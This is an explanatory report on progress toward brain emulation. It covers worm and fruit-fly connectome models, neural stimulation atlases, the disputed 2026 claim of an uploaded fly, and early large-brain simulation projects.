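Marblestone and colleagues estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take about 130,000 electrode contacts if software could perfectly match each spike to the neuron that fired it, and 7.5 million if it could separate only ten neurons per contact. Even ten was optimistic for the software of 2013. Perfect sorting may be impossible in principle, because each contact has about 800 neurons within range and its single noisy voltage trace may not hold enough information to separate them.

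They assumed that the hardware could take up at most 1 percent of the brain. Nobody knows the real limit, and the large implants they cited had displaced less than 0.1 percent. Neuropixels needles are about 70 by 20 microns across. If each extends four millimetres into the brain, about 750 fit within the 1 percent allowance. At 500 neurons each, they would record 375,000 neurons, or about half a percent of the neurons in the mouse's brain.

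Recording a whole mouse brain may still be possible. Marblestone and colleagues presented their numbers as first approximations and wanted to find ways around the limits they described. Past growth came largely from better microscopes, finer electrodes and faster electronics, but light beads microscopy is already close to the limits set by how much light tissue can tolerate and how long proteins take to glow. Another hundredfold increase will probably need a different method.

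### Why researchers also have to stimulate neurons

Even a complete recording might not determine the right model. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both and reaching B slightly later. Both models can reproduce the recording. A researcher could tell them apart by making A fire alone, because B would respond only if A drives it. Recording the third neuron would help, but Urai and colleagues cite work showing that even sophisticated methods can wrongly infer connections between neurons whose activity is highly correlated.

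Recording more hours of the same behaviour may not help much either, because large groups of neurons tend to share a few patterns of activity. Musacchio describes a study of walking in which three patterns accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the firing rates of a population of spinal neurons. A sample of the neurons may therefore be enough to predict walking. But a modeller who has to set thousands of separate synapses would struggle to do so from these recordings, because many different settings could produce the same patterns, as with the lobster's stomach rhythm.

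Researchers can break up these patterns by using light to switch on one neuron at a time. They have measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way in the worm. If each test took 30 seconds and the microscope could record all the other neurons at once, testing the 100,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish would take 35 days, and testing a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 66 years. To finish sooner, researchers would have to stimulate many neurons at once and work out each one's effect afterwards, or test a sample and assume that similar neurons behave alike.

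### Activity has to be caught in life

Mapping the brain's wiring doesn't face the same limits. Fixed tissue keeps for years, and a laboratory can work faster by dividing it among more microscopes. In a living brain, extra instruments compete for space and add heat, and unrecorded activity is lost. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect wiring maps of large brains to get far ahead of recordings of their activity.

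One proposed alternative is to have neurons record their own activity. In molecular recording, an enzyme inside each cell would copy a strand of DNA and make more or fewer errors depending on the cell's activity. Researchers could read the strands after the subject's death, at their own pace. Marblestone and colleagues thought this was within physical limits, but as of 2013 nobody had made it work in neurons. Timing accurate to a millisecond would also require a way to timestamp each strand.

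"Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, also focuses mainly on measurement. A digital twin brain is a model of one particular person's brain that researchers keep updating as the person changes. According to University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026), the review introduces a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which rates what a twin can achieve by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and by how well researchers can update them. The number of neurons in the model doesn't determine its rating. The review classes today's systems as partial counterparts that reproduce selected features of a brain without continuously tracking it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

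Zhang and her colleagues expect a human twin to combine electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the whole brain. Human-level AI would require less in one respect, since a generic emulation wouldn't need to keep up with any living person. But building one would still require data on how human neurons behave, which MRI can't measure cell by cell. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that the diffusion of water molecules limits MRI's resolution to about 40 microns. In mouse cortex, a cube that wide holds about six neurons.

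## Why is there still no faithful emulation of a worm?

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, and an ordinary home computer can easily simulate its 302 neurons. Yet no model reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour or learns as it does. Sceptics argue that if forty years were not enough to emulate 302 neurons, emulating the 86 billion in a human brain is hopeless. Schons calls this a common objection and replies that a small animal can be harder to record than a large one.

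A faithful emulation would have to reproduce the many things the worm does with its 302 neurons. When its food disappears, the worm searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. It also follows gradients of salt and temperature, has sleep-like states, and learns to approach smells it has encountered with food.

### OpenWorm

Researchers modelled the physics of the worm's crawling as early as 1991. In 2005 a project called Virtual C. elegans simulated how the worm controls its movement, using machine learning to fill in biophysical values that nobody had measured. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that began in 2011. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so that anyone could improve one part as new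 data arrived.

One module, c302, builds a model of the nervous system from the connectome, using either simple integrate-and-fire neurons or detailed ones with ion channels. Another, Sibernetic, simulates the soft body and the fluid or gel around it. In the project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the developers hoped that biologists would routinely use such simulations, for example to knock out parts of the nervous system at will.

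OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but it can't find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels electrically, so the modellers borrowed values from related channels in other species. The model also sent signals from the neurons to the body but not from the body to the neurons.

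That missing feedback may be essential to crawling. Many animals have a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without sensory input, but according to *The Virtual Patch Clamp* (2019), nobody had found one in the worm's connectome. In one model, the worm's sense of its own bending was enough to generate the crawling rhythm. Simulators without such feedback often drive their neurons with arbitrary, unrealistic inputs, and crawling produced that way is poor evidence of how the real worm crawls.

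### BAAIWorm

In December 2024 a Peking University team led by Lei Ma published BAAIWorm, which simulates a worm's neurons, body and surroundings together. The neurons respond to the concentration of food and drive 96 muscles in a body made of 3,341 tetrahedra. As the body moves through simulated fluid, the concentration the worm senses changes. The model reproduces one behaviour, zigzag movement towards food.

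The university's own account, the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, describes BAAIWorm as a network of all 302 neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the rest of the nervous system as work still to do. If they are right, the model includes 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half of what they require of a whole-brain model.

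The neurons themselves are very detailed. Each has many compartments less than two microns long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. But most of the numbers in the model don't come from measurements of the cell or synapse in question:

| Part of the model | Where its values come from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | electron microscope maps |
| Electrical properties of five neurons | checked against recordings from those types of cell |
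| Electrical properties of the other 131 | assigned by grouping neurons with similar functions |
| Properties of the synapses | adjusted until the network's activity matched brain-wide calcium imaging |
| Neuropeptides and learning | absent |

To set the synapses, the team compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in real worms. The average squared difference between the two sets of correlations was 0.076, so the typical error was √0.076, or about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a perfect match wouldn't show which neuron drives which. The fitting procedure also didn't require each synapse to have the effect its neurotransmitter would suggest, so it may have found a set of synapses that no worm has.

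The team then removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, and the virtual worm moved forward less well. Its movement therefore depends on the network, but this is weak evidence of a faithful emulation, because most controllers would fail with their parts disconnected. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence, since other researchers have made a worm's connectome drive a simulated fly's body.

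### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

To choose between models that match the same correlations, researchers need to know how each neuron affects the others. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022). They bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and coloured labels that identified each cell. They held an awake worm still, aimed a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at one neuron, and filmed the rest of the head. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

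Researchers used 113 worms to test 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. (The journal version, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, gives 23,433.) In 1,314 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. This count is a minimum because most of the remaining pairs also failed a separate test meant to show that there was no response, which leaves their status unknown.

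Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring could have predicted these results. They simulated the whole network rather than just counting the synapses between two cells, because a signal can also reach a neuron through several others. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with the real ones.

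The wiring had some predictive value, since directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other. But across all pairs of neurons, R² was negative, which means the simulation did worse than guessing the average response every time. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to get the best fit, without adding any connections. The predictions improved but were still poor. They treated the network as linear when fitting it, so a better method might predict more from the same wiring.

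Part of the mismatch comes from signals that bypass the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that stops neurons from releasing dense-core vesicles, the packets that hold neuropeptides and some other modulators. The wiring predicted these worms' responses better than it predicted those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded to the first in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants.

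The neuron RID is a clear example. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and none leads to the neurons URX, ADL or AWB. Yet when Randi and colleagues stimulated RID, all three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. Across the 53 pairs, the responses were about as fast as those elsewhere in the brain, so a modeller can't treat these peptides merely as a slowly changing background.

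The 53 pairs are only 4 percent of the 1,314, though the test excluded any pair that communicates by both routes. More importantly, the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly. Neuropeptides therefore explain only part of the failure.

### Models built on the new data

Randi and colleagues built a simulation from their measurements, without using a connectome. For each measured connection, a curve converts activity in the first neuron into a response in the second. The simulation predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than predictions from the wiring did. It did best when only six neurons drove all the activity, but the researchers had chosen those six because they gave the best match, so that result overstates the simulation's accuracy.

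Later modellers have combined the atlas with the wiring. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses an older type of model, in which the connectome determines the connections and voltages vary smoothly. It uses 23,180 pairs from the atlas to fit a readout, which converts the model's internal state into predicted responses. The signs of the synapses still come from separate predictions, so fitting the readout can improve the match without correcting wrong signs.

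*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, fits its model to brain-wide recordings instead. Each neuron's activity x_i follows

τ dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β Σ W_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ A_ij σ(x_j)

The term f_i describes what the neuron does without input, and τ sets the speed of the whole network. The W term represents gap junctions. The A term represents chemical synapses, where σ passes on only activity above zero. The equation applies only to a core group of neurons involved in movement. The model copies the activity of the other neurons from a recording, so it can't run in a situation that nobody has recorded.

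Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Quilee Simeon and others that left out biological detail and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. In the type of network that improved most with more data, each doubling of the data divided the error by 1.57. Thirty times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms, would be 4.9 doublings and would divide the error by about nine. If predictions then lasted nine times as long, they would reach about two minutes. Such a model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it would include neither senses nor behaviour.

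### Why has it taken so long?

The main reason is that modellers had the wiring for decades before they had much data on what it does. The forum post *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* compares a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. Biologists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and the colour labels that identify almost every cell date from 2021. Before then, a well-funded project could have paid for better tools, but the atlas of these labels did not yet exist.

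Neuropeptides are a serious gap in simulations of the worm. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounted for peptides. Tools for watching neurons release peptides in a living worm are still immature.

The worm's electrical signals are probably a smaller obstacle. Most of its neurons seem to use graded signals, voltages that rise and fall smoothly, although some fire spikes. This makes small errors more troublesome, because a graded neuron can pass on a slight difference in voltage that would never trigger a spike. But slow signals are easier to record with calcium imaging.

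Neural activity is hard to connect with behaviour because software can't reliably track the neurons of a crawling worm. But movement can't explain the poor predictions in the Princeton experiment, where the worms were immobile.

Problems with funding and organisation have also slowed the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, across all species. Worm laboratories usually win grants for narrow questions, and they collect data in different formats under different conditions. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called in 2021 for a dedicated institute to bring the necessary specialists together.

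### A plan to measure the whole nervous system

*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting the missing data systematically. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, the plan is nicknamed "The Worminator Project". The researchers want to find each neuron's input-output function, the rule that determines its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it. They would then combine these rules in a simulated body and world.

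Haspel and colleagues propose to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein. A machine would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope, flash a light over all of them without aiming at individual cells, and record every neuron about ten times per second. With 302 neurons per worm, about 72 percent of the worms would have one, two or three light-sensitive neurons (their figure is about 80 percent), and about 13 percent would have none and serve as controls.

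By one estimate, a single continuously running set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure how each neuron affects every other (roughly 90,000 pairs). This looks realistic, because each neuron would be light-sensitive in about 333 of the worms (50,000/150).

They also claim that the method could sample all combinations of a neuron's inputs, which is much harder. Any two given neurons would both be light-sensitive in only about two worms a year (50,000/150²). Any three would all be light-sensitive in about 0.015 worms a year, so a single set-up would miss more than 98 percent of the possible triples in a year. More set-ups and the worm's spontaneous activity would help, but a model would still have to extrapolate the effects of most combinations from a small sample.

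Pooling data from different worms is also a problem because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. An average of many working circuits may not work, as the crab and lobster research suggests. Haspel and colleagues would therefore model the variation as well as the average, and test whether a group of perhaps 1,000 slightly different virtual worms behaves like a group of real ones.

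Even complete success would not include learning, which Haspel and colleagues leave out of their minimum goals because it takes longer than the recordings they can make at this scale. Their model would have to reproduce the worm's basic movements, feeding, egg laying, defecation and mating, and they expect it to combine these into more complex behaviour such as fleeing from predators.

By September 2025 the plan's backers had not published a budget, and no research organisation was dedicated to emulating the worm. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence*, from October 2026, still takes its stimulation data from the Princeton atlas.

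### What the worm implies for larger brains

Forty years of failure to emulate the worm is not strong evidence against brain emulation, because modellers lacked suitable data for most of that time. The first large survey of how the worm's neurons affect one another is only four years old. The delay is better evidence that a connectome is not enough. This is also a problem for larger brains, where researchers will have to infer from structure what most neurons do. In the worm, they could not do this well even from wiring and gene activity together.

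Some of the obstacles to emulating the worm may be smaller in other animals. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may have slower or weaker effects in a large brain because they have further to spread. The worm also has very few neurons of each type, typically one on the left and one on the right. A modeller therefore has to measure almost every type separately, with few similar cells over which to average out errors. In a mouse, one set of measurements might serve for thousands of similar neurons.

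But in other ways the worm is easy to study. It is transparent and cheap to keep, researchers can identify each of its neurons by name, and they have mapped about ten individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is probably the only animal for which extremely detailed models are currently possible. Missing data is a reasonable excuse for now, but if a team carried out the full programme of stimulation and its model still didn't behave like a worm, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

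## What do the whole-brain models of the fruit fly show?

Models built from the fruit fly's wiring can predict which neurons trigger feeding and grooming, and how cells in its visual system respond to light and movement. They do this with almost no measurements of how individual neurons behave. But researchers have tested them on only a few circuits, and none of the models learns. Even so, a company claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded a fly.

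### From a wiring map to a working model

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain. That is about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, just above the 90 percent minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues proposed for whole-brain models.

The model's connections come from the map, and the strength of each connection is its number of synapses. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others in the model depends on its transmitter, which software predicted from the appearance of the neuron's synapses in electron microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate are treated as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

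Every neuron in the model follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations, with the same numbers:

τ_m dv/dt = −(v − V_rest) + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is −52 millivolts. The variable g, also in millivolts, represents recent input. It fades with a time constant τ_s of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. When it fires, g in each receiving neuron jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up if the connection is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory.

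For example, a spike arriving through ten excitatory synapses raises g by 2.75 millivolts. But g fades before the voltage can rise that far, so the voltage rises by only about 0.43 millivolts. Since a resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, it needs simultaneous spikes through about 160 synapses to fire.

The 0.275 was the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They took the other electrical values from earlier research on flies.

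### Following the taste of sugar

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Taste neurons on the mouthparts and legs send signals to the lower part of the brain. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes earlier experiments that traced paths of three or four synapses from there to the motor neurons. One of those motor neurons, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

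In the simulation, every neuron is silent until the researchers make the sugar-sensing neurons fire. At 10 spikes per second, these activate 45 neurons, and at 200 spikes per second they activate 455. MN9 is among the neurons that fire more as the sugar signal gets stronger. To find out which cells carry the signal, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the most active neurons one at a time, then silenced each one while the sugar neurons fired. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire. For 14 of these, silencing that neuron alone reduced MN9's firing by at least a fifth under some conditions.

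Shiu and colleagues chose the value 0.275 so that sugar neurons firing 100 times per second would drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum. MN9's response to sugar is therefore not itself a successful prediction. The response does depend on the real wiring, though, because MN9 responded in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 when the strengths were shuffled at random. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the real wiring if the shuffled networks also used 0.275, a value that may have suited only the original network.

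The intermediate neurons provide a better test. To check them in living flies, the researchers bred animals in which red light switches on a single type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis moved. They tested 106 types:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

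The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 92, or 87 percent. Comparing errors is more informative, since that rule makes 14 and the model makes five.

In total, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91 percent held. Excluding the 106 predictions above, in which most types did nothing, 84 percent held, or about 49 of the remaining 58.

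Some of the model's successes were surprising. It predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, Ir94e, would discourage feeding, but not strongly enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Both predictions were correct in living flies. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt.

The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78, so a person reading the map would expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. Simulating a network can therefore reveal more than counting its synapses. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that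 inhibit aBN1, which would explain its weaker effect, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

### What the model assumes

Almost everything in the model besides the connections is an assumption or an estimate. It gives every neuron the same threshold and speed, ignores neurons' shapes, and treats every synapse as equally strong. It leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and learning. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters, though they act more like neuromodulators.

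Some of the errors have identifiable causes. A neuron type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but the model failed to predict this. Phantom probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce that effect because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to inhibit. The model also missed the role of Usnea, another neuron type, which probably signals with neuropeptides that the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced.

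Whether a synapse excites or inhibits matters more than its exact strength. Raising or lowering all synaptic strengths by 30 percent reduced the model's accuracy only to between 85 and 88 percent. The model treats glutamate as inhibitory, but glutamate can excite some fly neurons, and the software can't identify which ones. When Shiu and colleagues made all glutamate neurons excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the test of 106 types rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. About a quarter of the neurons in the map use glutamate, so an error in its sign affects many cells in the same way, and averaging can't remove it.

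These results look much better than those for the worm, whose wiring predicted neural responses very poorly. This is partly because the fly model's test was easier. Most of its predictions were about whether something would happen at all in short, well-studied pathways, whereas the worm researchers tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons they had measured. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

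### Training a visual system to detect motion

Modellers can also infer unknown properties of neurons from the task the circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assembled it from maps of small regions and repeated the pattern across 721 columns, since the structure of the fly's visual system is nearly regular.

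Knowing the wiring greatly reduces the number of unknowns. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of a type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and that synapses between the same two types have the same strength. This left 734 numbers to estimate, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

To find these numbers, they trained the model on video clips to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. A small additional network converted the neurons' activity into this estimate. It received only the activity at a single moment, so the fly neurons had to detect motion by comparing one moment with the next.

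This task rules out most settings of the 734 numbers. For example, a type of neuron called T4c responds to bright edges moving upwards. In the best models, T4c receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a point just above it. An edge moving upwards reaches the lower point first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards reaches the upper point first, so the slower inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and cancels it. If the inhibition were as fast as the excitation, T4c would be much worse at distinguishing upward from downward motion.

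Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models without using recordings of neural activity, then compared the ten that did best at the task with findings from 26 earlier studies of living flies. Experiments had established whether 32 types of cell respond more strongly to light or dark. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 types, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, and matched much of what researchers had found about how those cells work.

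Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still correctly predicted the preferences for light and dark, but they were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Models given only which types connect, without the detailed wiring of individual cells, did poorly even after training.

However, the task doesn't always determine a single answer. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group, which preferred upward motion, did only 0.4 percent better than the group that preferred downward motion. A recording showing that T4c prefers upward motion would rule out the other two groups, and the remaining models would also get the light and dark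 preferences of two of its input cells right.

The method should work best where each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, as in real brains. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They kept the wiring, discarded the connection strengths, and retrained the networks. When each network had 10 percent of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the old and new networks had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 percent of the connections, it fell to 0.38.

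A bigger obstacle to using the method on a whole brain is that modellers have to know what each circuit does. Estimating motion is an unusually well-defined task, and nobody can specify what most of the human cortex does that precisely.

### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

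Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed taste and touch signals from the body to the brain model, then used the model's activity to determine what the body did next.

The brain model only supplied commands, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate fly movements, turned these commands into joint movements. The program took the commands from the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. In the program, one set the forward speed, two others steered, and another group started grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affected the body.

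They also fed the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the brain, but described this activity as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

*Муха на экране*, a review of the affair in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, traces the 91 percent figure to Shiu's paper, where it is the share of 164 predictions that matched experiments. The model in that paper had no body, and most of the predictions concerned a single movement of the proboscis. The figure didn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one. The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, couldn't work out what the number meant.

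Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed 95 percent accuracy for the same brain model in an earlier announcement, republished in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The Russian review points out that this number doesn't appear in Shiu's paper. It does match the 101 correct predictions out of 106.

Andregg mainly argued that a wiring map, synapse counts, predicted signs and a very simple neuron model had been enough to get this far, and that this suggested much of what a brain does is in its wiring. Shiu's experiments on feeding and grooming support this for some circuits, but the video adds little to that evidence. The company's technical post was more cautious than its announcement. It described the simulated fly as a first step and a platform for research, and said the work didn't prove that structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg also acknowledged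 that the simulated fly couldn't form long-term memories and the team couldn't trace its motor neurons to muscles because nobody had scanned the body.

Kenneth Hayworth, the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who would eventually upload a fly. Mindplex's writer agreed that "uploaded" was overhype, but thought the attempt and its preliminary results were worth celebrating.

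Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the controllers already handle walking and balance, so they can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at any moment. A short program could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched food, and otherwise walk towards the food. The video can't show whether the brain model made these choices for the right biological reasons.

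Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to the Russian review, the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

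Later in March, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team released *The digital sphinx*, a preprint about a simulated fly with the brain of a worm. They wanted to show how easily a model with the wrong biology can produce the right behaviour.

They turned the worm's 302-neuron connectome into an artificial network and kept its connections fixed. This network received sensory signals from a simulated fly's body, and a second network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. They trained the second network by reinforcement learning, in which it tried different leg movements and got a higher score the more closely they matched those of a real walking fly.

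The fly walked, with realistic joint movements and coordination between its six legs. Yet the worm has no legs, and a real fly controls its legs with more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in its whole body. The preprint suggests that a network with random connections would have worked equally well. The worm network only had to produce activity varied enough for the trained network to turn into steps.

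The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews. All three reviewers valued the warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. One pointed out that the team hadn't tested the claim about random networks, and asked for versions that replaced the worm's connectome with a shuffled one or a random network. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

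The other two reviewers thought it might have. Worms crawl and flies walk by moving rhythmically, so the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and used it. One of them suspected that the worm network would do worse at behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer also asked how Brunton's team would have discovered that the model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start.

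The experiment isn't a direct test of Eon's fly, because Brunton's team trained a network to produce walking from the worm's activity, whereas Eon's controllers could already produce walking and the brain model only determined when and where the fly went. But both cases show that lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation. The virtual fly described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* is an even clearer example, since it walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

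Newer maps should reduce the need for borrowed controllers. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the connections between a fly's nervous system and the rest of its body, which earlier maps had left out, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The male fly map of September includes the nerve cord, which handles much of the control of the legs. That map also inspired a wave of online videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several of them and found that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one piece of music, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

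### What would a better test look like?

A simple first test is to shuffle the connectome and leave everything else unchanged, including any training. If the virtual animal behaves just as well, its behaviour isn't evidence that the wiring is right. Shiu and colleagues ran this test on the sugar pathway. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers who combine connectomes with deep learning should use random wiring as a control.

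A harder test is to predict what happens when researchers interfere with neurons that they didn't use to build or adjust the model. They could silence a neuron in living flies and in the model, then compare how the behaviour changes. The worm-brained fly couldn't pass this test, because its neurons don't correspond to particular neurons in a fly. The test is one answer to the reviewer's question about how to recognise a useless model. Its scoring should account for how often a guess of "no effect" would be right, since most neurons have no effect on any given behaviour.

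Researchers should also compare the activity inside the model with recordings from living flies. The Carboncopies Foundation wants these comparisons to include periods when the fly isn't performing a task. Shiu's model would fail that test because its neurons are silent without input, whereas a living brain is always active. Another test is whether a model reproduces the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. In a real fly the patch persists in darkness, so a model should sustain it without visual input. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model of that circuit has reproduced the compass's dynamics, but nobody has shown this in Eon's fly.

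An emulation should also respond differently to the same input at different times. A hungry fly extends its proboscis for sugar that a well-fed one may ignore, and a fly that has received electric shocks along with a smell will later avoid that smell. An emulation that learns should acquire this aversion after about as many shocks as a real fly, and forget it at a similar rate.

To test an upload of one particular fly, researchers could teach the fly to avoid a smell before they preserve and map its brain. A faithful model of that brain should avoid the smell from the start, while a model of an untrained fly shouldn't. A model based only on synapse counts might fail this test, because learning can weaken a synapse without removing it.

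## What have simulations of mouse and human brains achieved, and what computing would an emulation need?

Simulations of mouse and human brains have to use estimated wiring, unlike the fly models, which use measured wiring. The largest simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but its neurons are very simple and it runs at 1/120 of natural speed. So far, researchers have learned more about computers than about brains from these simulations, which are also useful for checking calculations of the computing an emulation would need.

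### Henry Markram's ten-year forecast

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that a human brain could be built within ten years. His Blue Brain Project had begun in Switzerland in 2005 and aimed to build a detailed digital model of rodent brain tissue. The EU's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to lead, later included related goals. It started in 2013 with roughly €1 billion planned over a decade, according to Schons.

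Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In July 2014 more than 150 of them sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. They criticised the project's management and narrow focus, and warned that it would probably fail. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. Markram lost his leading role, and the project shifted towards tools and databases for other researchers.

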